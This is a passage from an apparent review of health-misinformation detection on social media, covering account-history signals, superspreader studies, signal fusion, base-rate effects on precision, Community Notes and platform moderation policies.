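Most posts don't link to a rated website, so the account's past behaviour is a useful alternative signal. It can help predict who will spread false health claims, but it cannot show whether a particular post is true. It is most useful for finding the few accounts that post much of the misinformation people reshare, and least useful for new accounts and people who post only one falsehood.

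### Account features

| Feature | Why it might help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Campaigns often open accounts just before using them | Every honest user starts with a new account |
| Verification | It can confirm who owns the account | A real person can post false claims |
| Followers and accounts followed | An account that follows thousands but has few followers may be spam | Sellers can buy followers |
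| Posting rhythm | Programs may post at regular intervals | A hospital may schedule its posts |
| Past posts | Some accounts promote false cures repeatedly | The next post may be accurate |
| Profile text | It may name an occupation or link to a shop | Anyone can write "doctor" |

Verification was a weak sign of reliability on Twitter in 2021. For *One year of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on Twitter*, Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues (2022) collected 294 million English tweets. On a typical day, about 15% of the accounts posting about vaccines were verified, compared with 6% of those linking to low-credibility sites. But the verified 6% received 34% of the retweets of such links. X has since begun selling its verification badge, so a detector trained on the old badge would give the wrong weight to the new one.

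Interval entropy measures how varied the gaps between an account's posts are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of gaps of length i. Suppose the herb seller's software posts every hour, while one of his customers posts by hand. Each account has eight gaps, rounded to whole hours.

| Account | Gaps in hours | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Herb seller | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
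| Customer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 9 | ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 | 1.75 bits |

In *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter*, Ghosh, Surachawala and Lerman (2011) used this measure on the retweets of individual links and found that regular automatic retweeting had lower entropy than human retweeting. The measure ignores the order of the gaps, so a program that cycled through eight different gaps would score 3 bits despite being perfectly predictable. It also needs more than a few posts, because an account with three posts has only two gaps and cannot score above 1 bit, even if a person runs it.

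### False cancer cures on Twitter

Ghenai and Mejova (2018), in *Fake Cures*, tried to predict which Twitter users would promote an ineffective cancer treatment. They built two groups from tweets of 2011 to 2013:

1. They listed 139 treatments that do not work against cancer, such as juicing and shark cartilage, and had an oncologist check the list.
2. Keyword searches found 39,675 users who had mentioned one of these treatments together with cancer. For comparison, the researchers took 676,236 users who had mentioned cancer from an existing collection of health tweets.
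3. They removed organisations, accounts without a recognisable personal name and accounts that averaged more than 24 tweets a day.
4. Paid workers labelled about 8,000 tweets, and classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest. This left a rumour group of 7,221 users who had claimed that a listed treatment helped to treat or cure cancer, and a control group of about 434,000 who had mentioned cancer but no cure.
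5. For the rumour group, they used only tweets from before each user's first false claim, and 4,212 users had at least 100 of these. Control users got a random cut-off date from a similar period.

The researchers then drew equal numbers of users from each group and fitted a logistic regression with LASSO, a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They added features one at a time, starting with those that improved the fit most.

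The abstract gives an accuracy of over 90%, but the paper reports no test on users held back from training. Its main result is a McFadden R² of 0.925, which compares the model's log-likelihood with that of a model without any features:

R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(no features)

With groups of equal size, a model without features gives each user a 50% chance of belonging to the right group. With an R² of 0.925, the fitted model gave the right group a geometric mean probability of about 95% across users (0.5^0.075). R² was still 0.906 when the researchers matched the groups on follower numbers, so popularity does not explain the result. Both figures measure how well the model fits the users it was trained on.

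The average number of syllables per word entered the model first. The table shows some of the published weights as changes in the odds of belonging to the rumour group, with the other features held constant.

| Change in the user's earlier tweets | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---:|
| 0.1 more syllables per word | 5.5 |
| 10 percentage points more retweets | 1.6 |
| One more link per ten tweets | 1.4 |
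| One more unit of interval entropy | 1.7 |
| 100 more tweets about cancer | about 1.1 |
| 10 percentage points more tweets with "I" or "we" | 0.9 |

Tentative language and words about eating and drinking also raised the odds. Verification had a huge negative weight, but so few users were verified that the estimate is meaningless. Ghenai and Mejova conclude that the rumour group used more sophisticated language and had little personal involvement with cancer. The syllable count supports the conclusion about language, but a standard readability score in the same model has the opposite sign, probably because the two measures overlap.

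They also take the irregular posting times as evidence that the rumour group was largely human. However, they had already removed the accounts most likely to be automated, which partly explains this result.

### False claims or a type of person?

The model detects a type of person using only their tweets from before the false claim. It therefore cannot assess the claim itself, and would give almost the same score to an accurate post and a false one from the same user on the same day. A dietitian who writes about food and cancer, links to studies and seldom mentions herself would fit much of the profile of a user who spreads rumours.

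The control group makes it hard to know how often that would happen. Its most common words include "love", "lol" and "haha", while the rumour group's include "health", "diet" and "news". The model may therefore have learned to tell health enthusiasts from everyone else who has mentioned cancer. A harder test would compare people who promote false cures with people who write about diet and cancer just as often but accurately.

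Using equal groups also makes the task look easier than it is. In the researchers' data, the rumour group made up about 1.6% of the users. Even if the model classified 90% of each group correctly, only about 13% of the users it flagged would belong to the rumour group.

### How few accounts spread most of it?

In its 2021 report *The Disinformation Dozen*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, attributed almost two thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve anti-vaccine campaigners.

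CCDH took 483 items from 30 anti-vaccine Facebook groups and counted how often Facebook users had shared each one. Items connected with the twelve accounted for 503,896 of the 689,404 shares, or 73%. In a separate sample of 123,494 anti-vaccine tweets, 21,351 featured one of the twelve, or 17%. Combining the two samples gives the headline figure of 65%, which therefore mostly reflects what circulated in those 30 Facebook groups.

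Facebook disputed this. Bickert (2021), in *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, objected that the groups were not representative and said the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. According to Engadget, CCDH's chief executive replied that Facebook had "grossly misrepresented" the research while withholding data on how many users had seen disinformation.

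CCDH's denominator contains only anti-vaccine content, while Facebook's includes every accurate post about vaccines, such as news stories and clinic opening hours. The same problem arises with the Twitter data of Pierri and colleagues, in which Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, was the most retweeted source of low-credibility vaccine links in 2021.

| What the researchers or company counted | Out of | Share |
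|---|---|---:|
| Shares of items connected with the twelve | Shares of 483 items from anti-vaccine Facebook groups | 73% |
| Tweets featuring the twelve | A sample of anti-vaccine tweets | 17% |
| Views of the twelve's vaccine posts and links | Views of all vaccine content on Facebook | 0.05% |
| Retweets of Kennedy's low-credibility links | Retweets of all low-credibility vaccine links | 13.4% |
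| The same retweets | All vaccine tweets | about 0.2% |

The twelve could have had both 73% of the shares of anti-vaccine content on Facebook and 0.05% of all views of vaccine content only if anti-vaccine content was extremely rare there. If they also had 73% of its views, it would have made up 0.07% of all views of vaccine content. On Twitter, 1.5% of vaccine tweets linked to low-credibility sites. If Facebook was similar, the twelve had about 3% of the anti-vaccine views. This comparison across platforms and measures is rough, but it suggests that the 73% does not hold for Facebook as a whole. A platform that wants to reduce the supply of misinformation needs to know what share of it each account produces, while the share of all views shows how much a typical reader sees.

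The later paper *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2022) did not choose accounts in advance, but still found that a small number originated most low-credibility retweets. The researchers ranked accounts by their behaviour in January and February 2020, then measured their share of these retweets over the next eight months. The top ten accounts originated over 34%, and the top 1,000 originated 73% to 78%. Of the top-ranked accounts still active when the researchers classified them, 52% were political, so concentration may differ for health misinformation.

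Their preferred ranking adapts the h-index, a measure of scholars' influence. An account's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its low-credibility posts each got at least h retweets. If the herb seller's posts got 50, 9, 4, 3 and 1 retweets, his h-index is 3. Someone with a single low-credibility post has an h-index of 1, even if that post got 100,000 retweets.

This ranking misses accounts that mostly reshare. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano, 2026) also scores how early an account reshares low-credibility posts. The third account to reshare a post that gets 100 reshares earns 98 points (100 − 3 + 1), and an account's score is its average over the low-credibility posts it reshared. Original posters still dominated the top of the ranking, but heavy resharers were more common further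 down.

A large audience is no evidence that an account's claims are false, because a small share of accounts also spreads much of the true information. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them (0.3%) shared 80% of the fake news, while 11,199 (1.7%) shared 80% of the other political news. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) identifies superspreaders who support mainstream science as well as contrarian ones. The contrarians covered a narrower range of topics, but the two groups used fairly similar vocabulary.

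### Bots and accounts run by language models

Automation is a poor guide to who originates misinformation. Pierri and colleagues used BotometerLite, a program that scores from 0 to 1 how likely an account is to be automated. The typical daily average was 0.25 for tweets with low-credibility links and 0.22 for vaccine tweets in general. That difference is statistically significant across millions of tweets but far too small to classify one account. In the ranking experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, the bot score did worst of four measures. Most of the low-credibility content remained even after the researchers removed more than 2,000 of the accounts it ranked highest. They suggest that bots mainly reshare what others have written.

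*Unmasking Superspreaders* (Kramer, Greve and colleagues, 2026) compared people and bots that spread COVID-19 conspiracy theories in 2020. The most influential people used more complex language than the bots, which used more hashtags. This fits the long words in Ghenai and Mejova's rumour group and is a reason not to treat polished writing as a sign of reliability. However, the researchers identified bots with Botometer X, which uses language as evidence, so the tool may account for part of the difference.

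These Twitter data all predate ChatGPT, so they can't tell us how often accounts run by today's language models would be detected. Research reviewed by Wei and colleagues shows how such accounts could avoid the older signals. Language models can simulate a person's character, write comments and change account details to look more human, and other systems learn when to post without being caught. An operator could also copy the gaps between a real person's posts, which would give the bot the same interval entropy as that person.

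Comparing accounts may work better than scoring each one separately. Verdolotti and colleagues include a measure of coordination, because groups that push the same messages tend to behave alike. A hundred fake nurse accounts may each look convincing, but it is suspicious if they all recommend the same tea within an hour. Language models can vary the wording, but the accounts still have to promote the same product.

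### When an account's record misleads

New accounts have no record to check. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, about 13% of retweets of low-credibility content went to accounts that had posted none during the two months used for ranking, so the ranking could not include them. Many of these accounts were probably not new.

A bought account is harder to recognise because it comes with years of harmless posts and real followers. A hijacked account has the same advantage until its owner recovers it. A detector could look for a sudden change in topic, language or posting rhythm, and give less weight to anything before the change. But this check would also flag people who start posting about cancer because they have just been diagnosed with it.

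Impersonators exploit a person's reputation without taking over their account. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that scammers use AI-generated likenesses of renowned doctors to promote fake treatments. One target was Sanjay Gupta, a neurosurgeon and CNN's medical correspondent. A detector that counts a doctor's face or an "MD" in the profile in a post's favour would rate these claims as more reliable. It is safer to check whether the doctor's hospital or own website links to the account, although a real doctor's account can also be hijacked.

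Confirming that a doctor is real does not show that the claim is true either. Stanislaw Burzynski, a physician in Texas, promoted an unproven cancer therapy for decades. In 2017 the state's medical board put him on probation for five years and ordered him to pay $60,000 in fines and restitution for not adequately informing patients about their treatment. Ghenai and Mejova found 7,889 tweets about him or his therapy, some praising it and others exposing it. A detector that rated claims from licensed doctors as more credible would have scored his above those of the bloggers who criticised him.

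Ordinary people who post one falsehood, like the parent who shares a false fever remedy in good faith, are at the other extreme. Their posting histories give no warning, and the h-index, by design, doesn't pick them out. Even among the superspreaders that DeVerna and colleagues identified by h-index, the median account sent only 7% of its links to low-credibility sources. A detector that flagged all of that account's links would flag 93 other links for every seven low-credibility ones.

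### Objections to scoring people

Scoring individuals can penalise them for what similar people do. Women, older adults and Republicans were over-represented among the supersharers in the voter study. A model that learned to use age or political vocabulary would cast suspicion on many people who had never shared a false story. Errors may also affect minorities disproportionately. Ghenai and Mejova's name filter removed 38% of the accounts in the rumour group. They acknowledge that it may have excluded minorities whose names were missing from their dictionary, and how well the model works for those people is unknown.

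The privacy objection is that people who post publicly about an illness don't expect officials to calculate how likely they are to spread rumours. About 163,000 of the control users had tweeted about a personal experience of cancer, either their own or that of someone close to them. Ghenai and Mejova suggest using models that predict who will spread rumours to find these people early and send them tailored persuasion, so some would be contacted before they had posted anything false. They also warn that faulty policies could lead to misuse of the method and discourage people from seeking information.

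Telling bots from people matters more when a platform may suspend the account. Kramer and colleagues argue that a platform can suspend bots without side effects, but must weigh freedom of expression before suspending people. Platforms may also apply their rules unevenly. Of the 250 superspreaders that DeVerna and colleagues examined, 19% had verified accounts, but only 3% of the suspended ones did.

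Scoring accounts doesn't have to mean punishing them. Verdolotti and colleagues propose ranking accounts so that moderators know which to monitor first. Moderators would then judge each post on its content, and an accurate post from a high-ranked account would stay up. This is a much better use of the evidence, since a record of repeated falsehoods is a good reason to check a post but not to remove it.

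Ranking can still treat people unequally. Suppose Ana and Ben each publish 100 posts, ten of them false, but Ana has the higher score. If moderators check 50 of her posts and five of his, they will find about five false posts by Ana and probably none or one by Ben. If they use those findings to update the scores, Ana will look far worse than Ben although both posted the same number of false claims. Moderators could reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of posts from all accounts and using only that sample to update the scores.

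## Do combined signals work well enough for use on a platform?

Combined signals work well enough to help a platform choose which health posts human reviewers should check, but not to remove posts without that review. Adding evidence about spread and accounts to a good text classifier has brought small gains or none on health data. Where misinformation is rare, even if a detector has excellent test scores, most of the posts it flags will be accurate.

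### Joining features or merging scores

Papanikou and colleagues note that most research on detection in social media combines content, propagation and source signals. One method, early fusion, joins all the features into one input for a single classifier. Late fusion trains a separate detector for each signal and merges their scores, for example by averaging them.

The difference matters most when a signal is missing. Suppose each signal is a single number between 0 and 1. A day after the thistle-root post appears, it has 0.9 for content, 0.8 for source and 0.7 for propagation. An early-fusion classifier has learned these weights:

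z = −4 + 3 × content + 2 × source + 3 × propagation, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The late-fusion detector simply averages the three numbers. In the first minutes after publication, neither has a propagation signal.

| Propagation signal | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present (0.7) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Missing, counted as 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Missing, replaced by the average post's 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
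| Missing, left out | Needs another classifier | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.6, counting the missing signal as 0 would leave the post unflagged. Late fusion easily avoids this by averaging only the two scores it has. But a plain average gives a weak detector as much influence as a strong one, and it cannot reflect that a phrase is normal on a hospital's account but alarming on a shop's. An early-fusion classifier such as a random forest can learn such combinations of wording and source.

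Developers can train an early-fusion classifier to handle missing signals by hiding signals at random during training and adding a feature that records whether a signal is missing. However, the classifier can learn to use that feature as a shortcut. If a platform deleted many tweets about false articles before researchers collected the data, the absence of tweets would predict the label in that dataset, but it would not help show whether a post published a minute ago is false.

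### What combination added on health data

The broadest comparison on health data comes from Di Sotto and Viviani (2022), in *Health Misinformation Detection in the Social Web*. After downloading and cleaning the data, they had 1,820 items from CoAID, 1,910 from ReCOVery, and 594 press releases and 1,498 news stories from the two halves of FakeHealth.

The study represented the text either as word counts or as GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. It added 119 other features by early fusion. The classifiers were four classical methods (gradient boosting, logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forests) and two neural networks. The CNN detects short, informative sequences of words, and the Bi-LSTM processes the text in both directions. The baselines were two earlier methods: LIWC, which counts words in psychological categories, and HPN,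 which uses only propagation. The table shows ROC-AUC from five-fold cross-validation.

| Method | CoAID | ReCOVery | FakeHealth releases | FakeHealth stories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN, text only | 0.973 | 0.913 | 0.661 | 0.700 |
| CNN, all features | 0.962 | 0.896 | 0.645 | 0.698 |
| Bi-LSTM, text only | 0.848 | 0.734 | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| Bi-LSTM, all features | 0.849 | 0.741 | 0.563 | 0.656 |
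| Best classical method, all features | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| LIWC | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.608 | 0.694 |
| HPN | 0.844 | 0.716 | 0.581 | 0.563 |

The extra features lowered the CNN's score on all four collections, by 0.002 to 0.017. The change in the Bi-LSTM's score ranged from a loss of 0.020 to a gain of 0.007. The classical methods with all features scored significantly higher than the CNN on the press releases, lower on CoAID and about the same on the other two.

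Di Sotto and Viviani conclude that the additional features matter more for classical methods. That is plausible, but they did not test those methods on word counts or GloVe vectors alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.925 or 0.921 came from the combination. Their neural networks also had an advantage, because the researchers used the loss on the test data to decide when to stop training.

They then tested each group of features without the text representation, using the classical methods.

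| Feature group | Features | CoAID | ReCOVery | FakeHealth releases | FakeHealth stories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotion | 38 | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.576 | 0.630 |
| Style | 25 | 0.601 | 0.774 | 0.625 | 0.532 |
| Medical and commercial terms, links | 4 | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.595 | 0.633 |
| Propagation | 36 | 0.729 | 0.886 | 0.525 | 0.548 |
| User profiles | 16 | 0.847 | 0.795 | 0.602 | 0.563 |

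Di Sotto and Viviani infer that propagation and user profiles suit informal content, such as the COVID-19 news and claims in CoAID and ReCOVery, while style and medical terms suit formal writing about treatments. The evidence for the first claim is clear. The evidence for the second is weaker, since style did best on the press releases but worst on the news stories, and no feature group scored above 0.633 on either. They suggest that emotion helped with the news stories because those drew by far the most reactions on Twitter.

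The labels may explain the pattern as well as formality does. ReCOVery labels stories by publisher, so a classifier could recognise each publisher's audience, while FakeHealth's ratings of the reporting have less to do with who shares a story. Only 42,153 of ReCOVery's 140,820 tweets (30%) remained after downloading and cleaning, compared with 82% of the tweets about the FakeHealth stories, so a classifier may also have used the number of missing tweets as a shortcut.

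Other experiments only partly fill the gap. SAFER's five-point gain on the FakeHealth stories suggests that combining signals can help. The 2026 ablation by Sikosana and colleagues used only features from the text, so it doesn't show how much data on spread or accounts would add.

### Why 95% can mean 16%

Suppose 100 of 10,000 health posts are false, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the false posts and 495 of the 9,900 true ones, so only 16% of the 590 flagged posts are false (its precision).

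On a test set with equal numbers of true and false posts, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Nothing about the detector has changed except the base rate b, the share of posts that are false:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

Base rates vary widely with the topic and with how researchers choose posts. *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* cites an estimate that about 30% of cancer posts on four platforms contain misinformation. In the Reddit cancer communities that Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied, two language models jointly flagged 1.29% of posts. At a base rate of 30%, the example detector would flag 3,200 posts, and about 89% of those would contain misinformation.

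A platform can reduce the reviewers' work by raising the threshold. The rates in the second and third rows are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | False posts caught | True posts flagged | Precision | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 49 hours |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% | 15 hours |
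| High | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 10 | 83% | 5 hours |

The highest threshold saves 44 hours of work but misses 45 more false posts. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judge 90% of posts correctly, they will correctly label about 85 of the 95 false posts in the first row as false, but also mislabel about 50 of the 495 true ones. Roughly 37% of the posts they label false would then be true.

Raw scores can also mislead whoever sets the threshold. A detector trained on equal numbers of true and false posts might give a post a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1 that it is false. If only 1% of posts on the platform are false, the correct odds are 19 × 1/99, or about 0.19 to 1, which is a 16% chance that the post is false.

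### Which posts should reviewers see first?

Reviewers seldom have time to check every flagged post, so they have to choose which to check first. One option is to rank posts by multiplying the corrected probability that each is false by its expected views and a rating of the harm it could do. The three invented posts below illustrate this.

| Post | Chance it is false | Expected views | Harm if false (1–10) | Priority |
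|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Drink diluted bleach for flu" | 0.70 | 20,000 | 10 | 140,000 |
| "Honey cures any cough overnight" | 0.90 | 50,000 | 1 | 45,000 |
| "Thistle-root tea dissolves tumours" | 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 3,040 |

A queue sorted by the chance of falsehood would put the tea post first and the bleach post last. Multiplying reverses the order, so reviewers reach the most dangerous popular post sooner without checking more posts.

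The harm rating is the weak point, because even experts often disagreed about harm when they judged the Reddit cancer posts. The number of views can also be misleading. If the 400 people who see the tea post are newly diagnosed patients in a support group, it may do more damage than the honey post does among 50,000 people. A platform could reserve some of its reviewers' time for posts in such groups and for random checks.

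### What Meta removes and what it leaves up

According to Meta's *Misinformation* policy, the company removes false health claims only when they are likely to contribute directly to imminent harm. These include claims that vaccines cause autism and that vitamin C works as well as vaccines. The policy also covers dangerous "miracle cures" with no legitimate health use, such as bleach or black salve.

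A text classifier could easily miss some distinctions in the rules. Meta removes the claim that the polio vaccine does nothing to prevent the disease, but allows people to say that a COVID-19 vaccine doesn't stop them from catching COVID-19. The thistle-root post would probably stay up because the tea itself is unlikely to injure anyone, even though a patient who drinks it instead of having surgery might die. Meta is stricter with advertisers, and its *Vaccine Discouragement* rule bans any ad that advises people not to get vaccinated.

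How Meta handles less dangerous claims depends on the country. Outside the United States, professional fact-checkers still rate viral posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace this programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. An algorithm publishes a note when enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026), a "false" rating from a fact-checker used to reduce a post's reach, but a note does not.

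Automation has contributed most by finding copies of claims that people had already checked. Meta's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (2020) reports that the company labelled about 50 million COVID-19 posts in April 2020 using around 7,500 fact-checking articles, an average of nearly 6,700 labels per article. Recognising a known claim is easier than judging a new one, but it only works after somebody has checked the claim.

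Notes don't multiply this way because users have to write and rate a separate one for each copy. Mündges, who argues for professional fact-checking, compares about 50,000 notes in the United States over a year and a half with 49.34 million fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. The markets differ, and he knew of no comparable US figure for labels. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a Meta spokesperson says that notes now appear on twice as many US posts a day as fact-checks did.

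Even if that is right, notes often miss the claims that fact-checkers consider worth correcting. Mantzarlis looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about a children's vaccine and the health benefits of nicotine pouches.

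### How well do user-written notes work for health?

Most of the measured results come from X because it publishes its notes data. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, analysed 30,791 English notes on health posts up to August 2025. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, extended the collection to 48,295 notes by October. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reviews related research on accuracy and timing.

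| Measure on X | Result | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Median time from a health post to its first note | 10.4 hours | Wu and colleagues |
| Median time from that note to a verdict on its helpfulness | 7.2 hours | Wu and colleagues |
| Health notes that got a verdict | 13.1% | Fu and colleagues |
| Health notes rated helpful, the only ones readers see | 10.1% | Fu and colleagues |
| COVID-19 vaccine notes that medical professionals judged accurate | 98% | *Needs More Ratings* |
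| Share of a post's engagement that comes before a note appears (all subjects) | About 80% | *Needs More Ratings* |

Judged as a detector, notes have high precision and low recall. Wu and colleagues give the typical delay as 17.6 hours, which is the sum of the two medians, although the median of the total delay can differ from that sum. With a delay of 17.6 hours, a note would have appeared after about three quarters of the retweets of the false Zika tweets described earlier.

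Language models can shorten the wait for a note to be written. X has allowed AI note writers since July 2025, and eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to a report that Mündges cites. Fu and colleagues built EvoNote, which searches for evidence, writes a note and stores lessons from each attempt for later posts. It takes under two minutes on average. A language model used as a judge rated EvoNote's notes above human-written ones in 89.6% of comparisons. The model's choices matched the human majority's 91% of the time in a blind check, but nobody tested whether X's users would rate the notes as helpful. The notes would still have to wait for raters.

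Those raters don't always reward accuracy. Wu and colleagues took notes that users had rated helpful and checked them for relevant evidence, then for faithful use of sources, then for helpfulness. Only 73% passed all three checks. The researchers conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, a weakness that an influx of fluent AI notes would make more serious. Language models did most of the checking, so some of the failures may be the models' errors.

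Asking a chatbot directly is no substitute for a note. In a study that Glauser describes, Perplexity and Grok rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts labelled misleading in notes. Users submitted far fewer notes after Grok became available on X in March 2025, possibly because they were asking Grok instead.

### YouTube, and what platforms don't publish

YouTube relies more on pointing viewers to good sources. It shows panels that describe the source of a health video, and its search results include shelves of videos from selected health channels. In some countries, first-aid videos can appear at the top of searches about choking or heart attacks. YouTube's help page gives no figures on whether these features lead viewers to choose better videos or believe fewer false claims.

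Deseret News (2025) reports that YouTube had withdrawn its separate COVID-19 rules by December 2024. YouTube's broader medical misinformation policy still applies, according to CBS News. In September 2025, YouTube's parent company told Congress that creators banned under the old rules could return and that YouTube "will not empower third-party fact-checkers", according to EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations*.

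Meta is moving towards using notes more widely. In March 2026 the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* expressed serious doubts that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because they appear late and in small numbers. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, could not assess the US programme because Meta gave it only confidential, high-level figures, such as the average time to consensus. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* reply in June stressed that notes don't replace the rules on removal. In September Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checking continues for now. Mündges objects that the company has set no target for speed or coverage.

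There is better evidence on labels than on notes or panels. In an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans, reported by Glauser, fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even people who distrusted fact-checkers became 16% less willing to share them. But in the experiment, only false headlines carried a warning. A platform that labelled everything the example detector flagged would put warnings on five accurate posts for every false one.

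Platforms can remind users to think about accuracy without having to detect misinformation. Glauser describes a trial with 33 million Facebook users in which ads with these reminders reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% among people who had shared it before. On Twitter, the reduction was up to 6.3%. Neither trial was specifically about health.

### Languages with little training data

Only two of the 43 papers reviewed by Schlicht and colleagues studied multilingual or cross-lingual detection. Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, found no health misinformation dataset in Bangla, so they made one from an English collection of mental-health videos. Software translated the transcripts of 286 videos, two native speakers corrected the translations, and an expert labelled the health claims and the misinformation. The researchers then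 prompted small language models, which are cheap to run locally, to extract and judge the claims. The table pools the results from all the videos.

| Model | English F1 | Bangla F1 | Bangla precision | Bangla recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4 | 42.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 55.7% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 23.4% | 50.2% | 15.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 19.9% | 17.0% | 36.4% | 11.1% |
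| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | 14.9% | 40.7% | 9.2% |

The best two models were usually right when they flagged something in Bangla, but they missed about half of what they should have found. The other three did worse in Bangla than in English and missed more than 80%.

These figures warrant caution because the paper describes them in some places as scores for extracting claims and in others as scores for detecting misinformation. Phi-4's 21-point gain after translation is also odd, and Farid and colleagues don't explain it. When they averaged F1 over videos, no model scored above about 16%. They take this as a sign of very uneven performance, but the low averages may instead come from counting videos without misinformation as zero.

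Translated transcripts are probably easier than real Bangla posts, which may contain slang, English words and local remedies that no American video mentions.

Another option is to train a detector in one language and use it in another. Farid and colleagues describe a study that did this with English, Arabic, Chinese, Turkish and Polish. Transfer worked well between Arabic and Chinese because both collections dealt with COVID-19. It worked poorly between English and Polish, which are more closely related but had collections on different subjects. For a dengue outbreak in Bangladesh, Spanish posts about dengue might therefore be more useful training data than Bangla posts about cancer.

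User-written notes have a similar problem. Evidence submitted to the Oversight Board suggests that notes on X in languages other than English are much less likely to get ratings or appear. The Board advised Meta to delay introducing notes wherever it cannot support the local mix of languages.

### Weighing false alarms against missed falsehoods

Health misinformation that goes undetected can harm people. Chen and colleagues link claims that bleach prevents COVID-19 to a spike in bleach poisonings. Papanikou and colleagues mention patients who stopped taking blood-pressure drugs after reading that the drugs cause cancer. *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* cites research linking delay or refusal of proven treatment to a life expectancy up to 2.5 times shorter for some cancer patients.

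The harm from false alarms is harder to count. A patient who writes "This drug gave me terrible muscle pain" may be describing a real side effect, even if the wording closely resembles a rumour about the drug. Removing the post would deprive other patients of a useful warning and might discourage its author from sharing such experiences. Meta acknowledges that people tell stories with inaccuracies and share opinions that others consider false, and says it prefers to add information in those cases.

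Scientists who question official advice face a similar risk, because a detector that treats the advice as true will flag sound objections along with baseless ones. During the COVID-19 emergency, Meta removed posts that made any of 80 listed claims. The Oversight Board accepted removal as an exceptional measure but told Meta to reassess the list, because the company had not checked with the health authorities whether their verdicts still held. If each entry had an expiry date, someone would have to review the evidence again.

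A simple rule connects these costs to a threshold. Let M be the cost of leaving a false post alone and F the cost of acting against a true one. Acting is worthwhile if the chance p that the post is false satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 10, wrongly labelling a true post does 1 unit of harm, and wrongly removing it does 30. Labelling a post then makes sense if the chance that it is false is above 9%, and removing it makes sense only if that chance is above 75%. The average flagged post in the earlier example has a 16% chance of being false, which is high enough for a label but far too low for removal. These harm values are invented, and real ones would differ between a bleach recipe and a claim about honey.

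Labelling posts freely may do more harm than it seems, because warnings can also make people doubt accurate information. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News Among U.S. Adults* reports this effect from media literacy training. If hundreds of wrong labels did the same, F would have to account for patients who stopped believing good advice. If F were 3 instead of 1, the threshold for a label would rise to 23%, and the average flagged post would no longer qualify.
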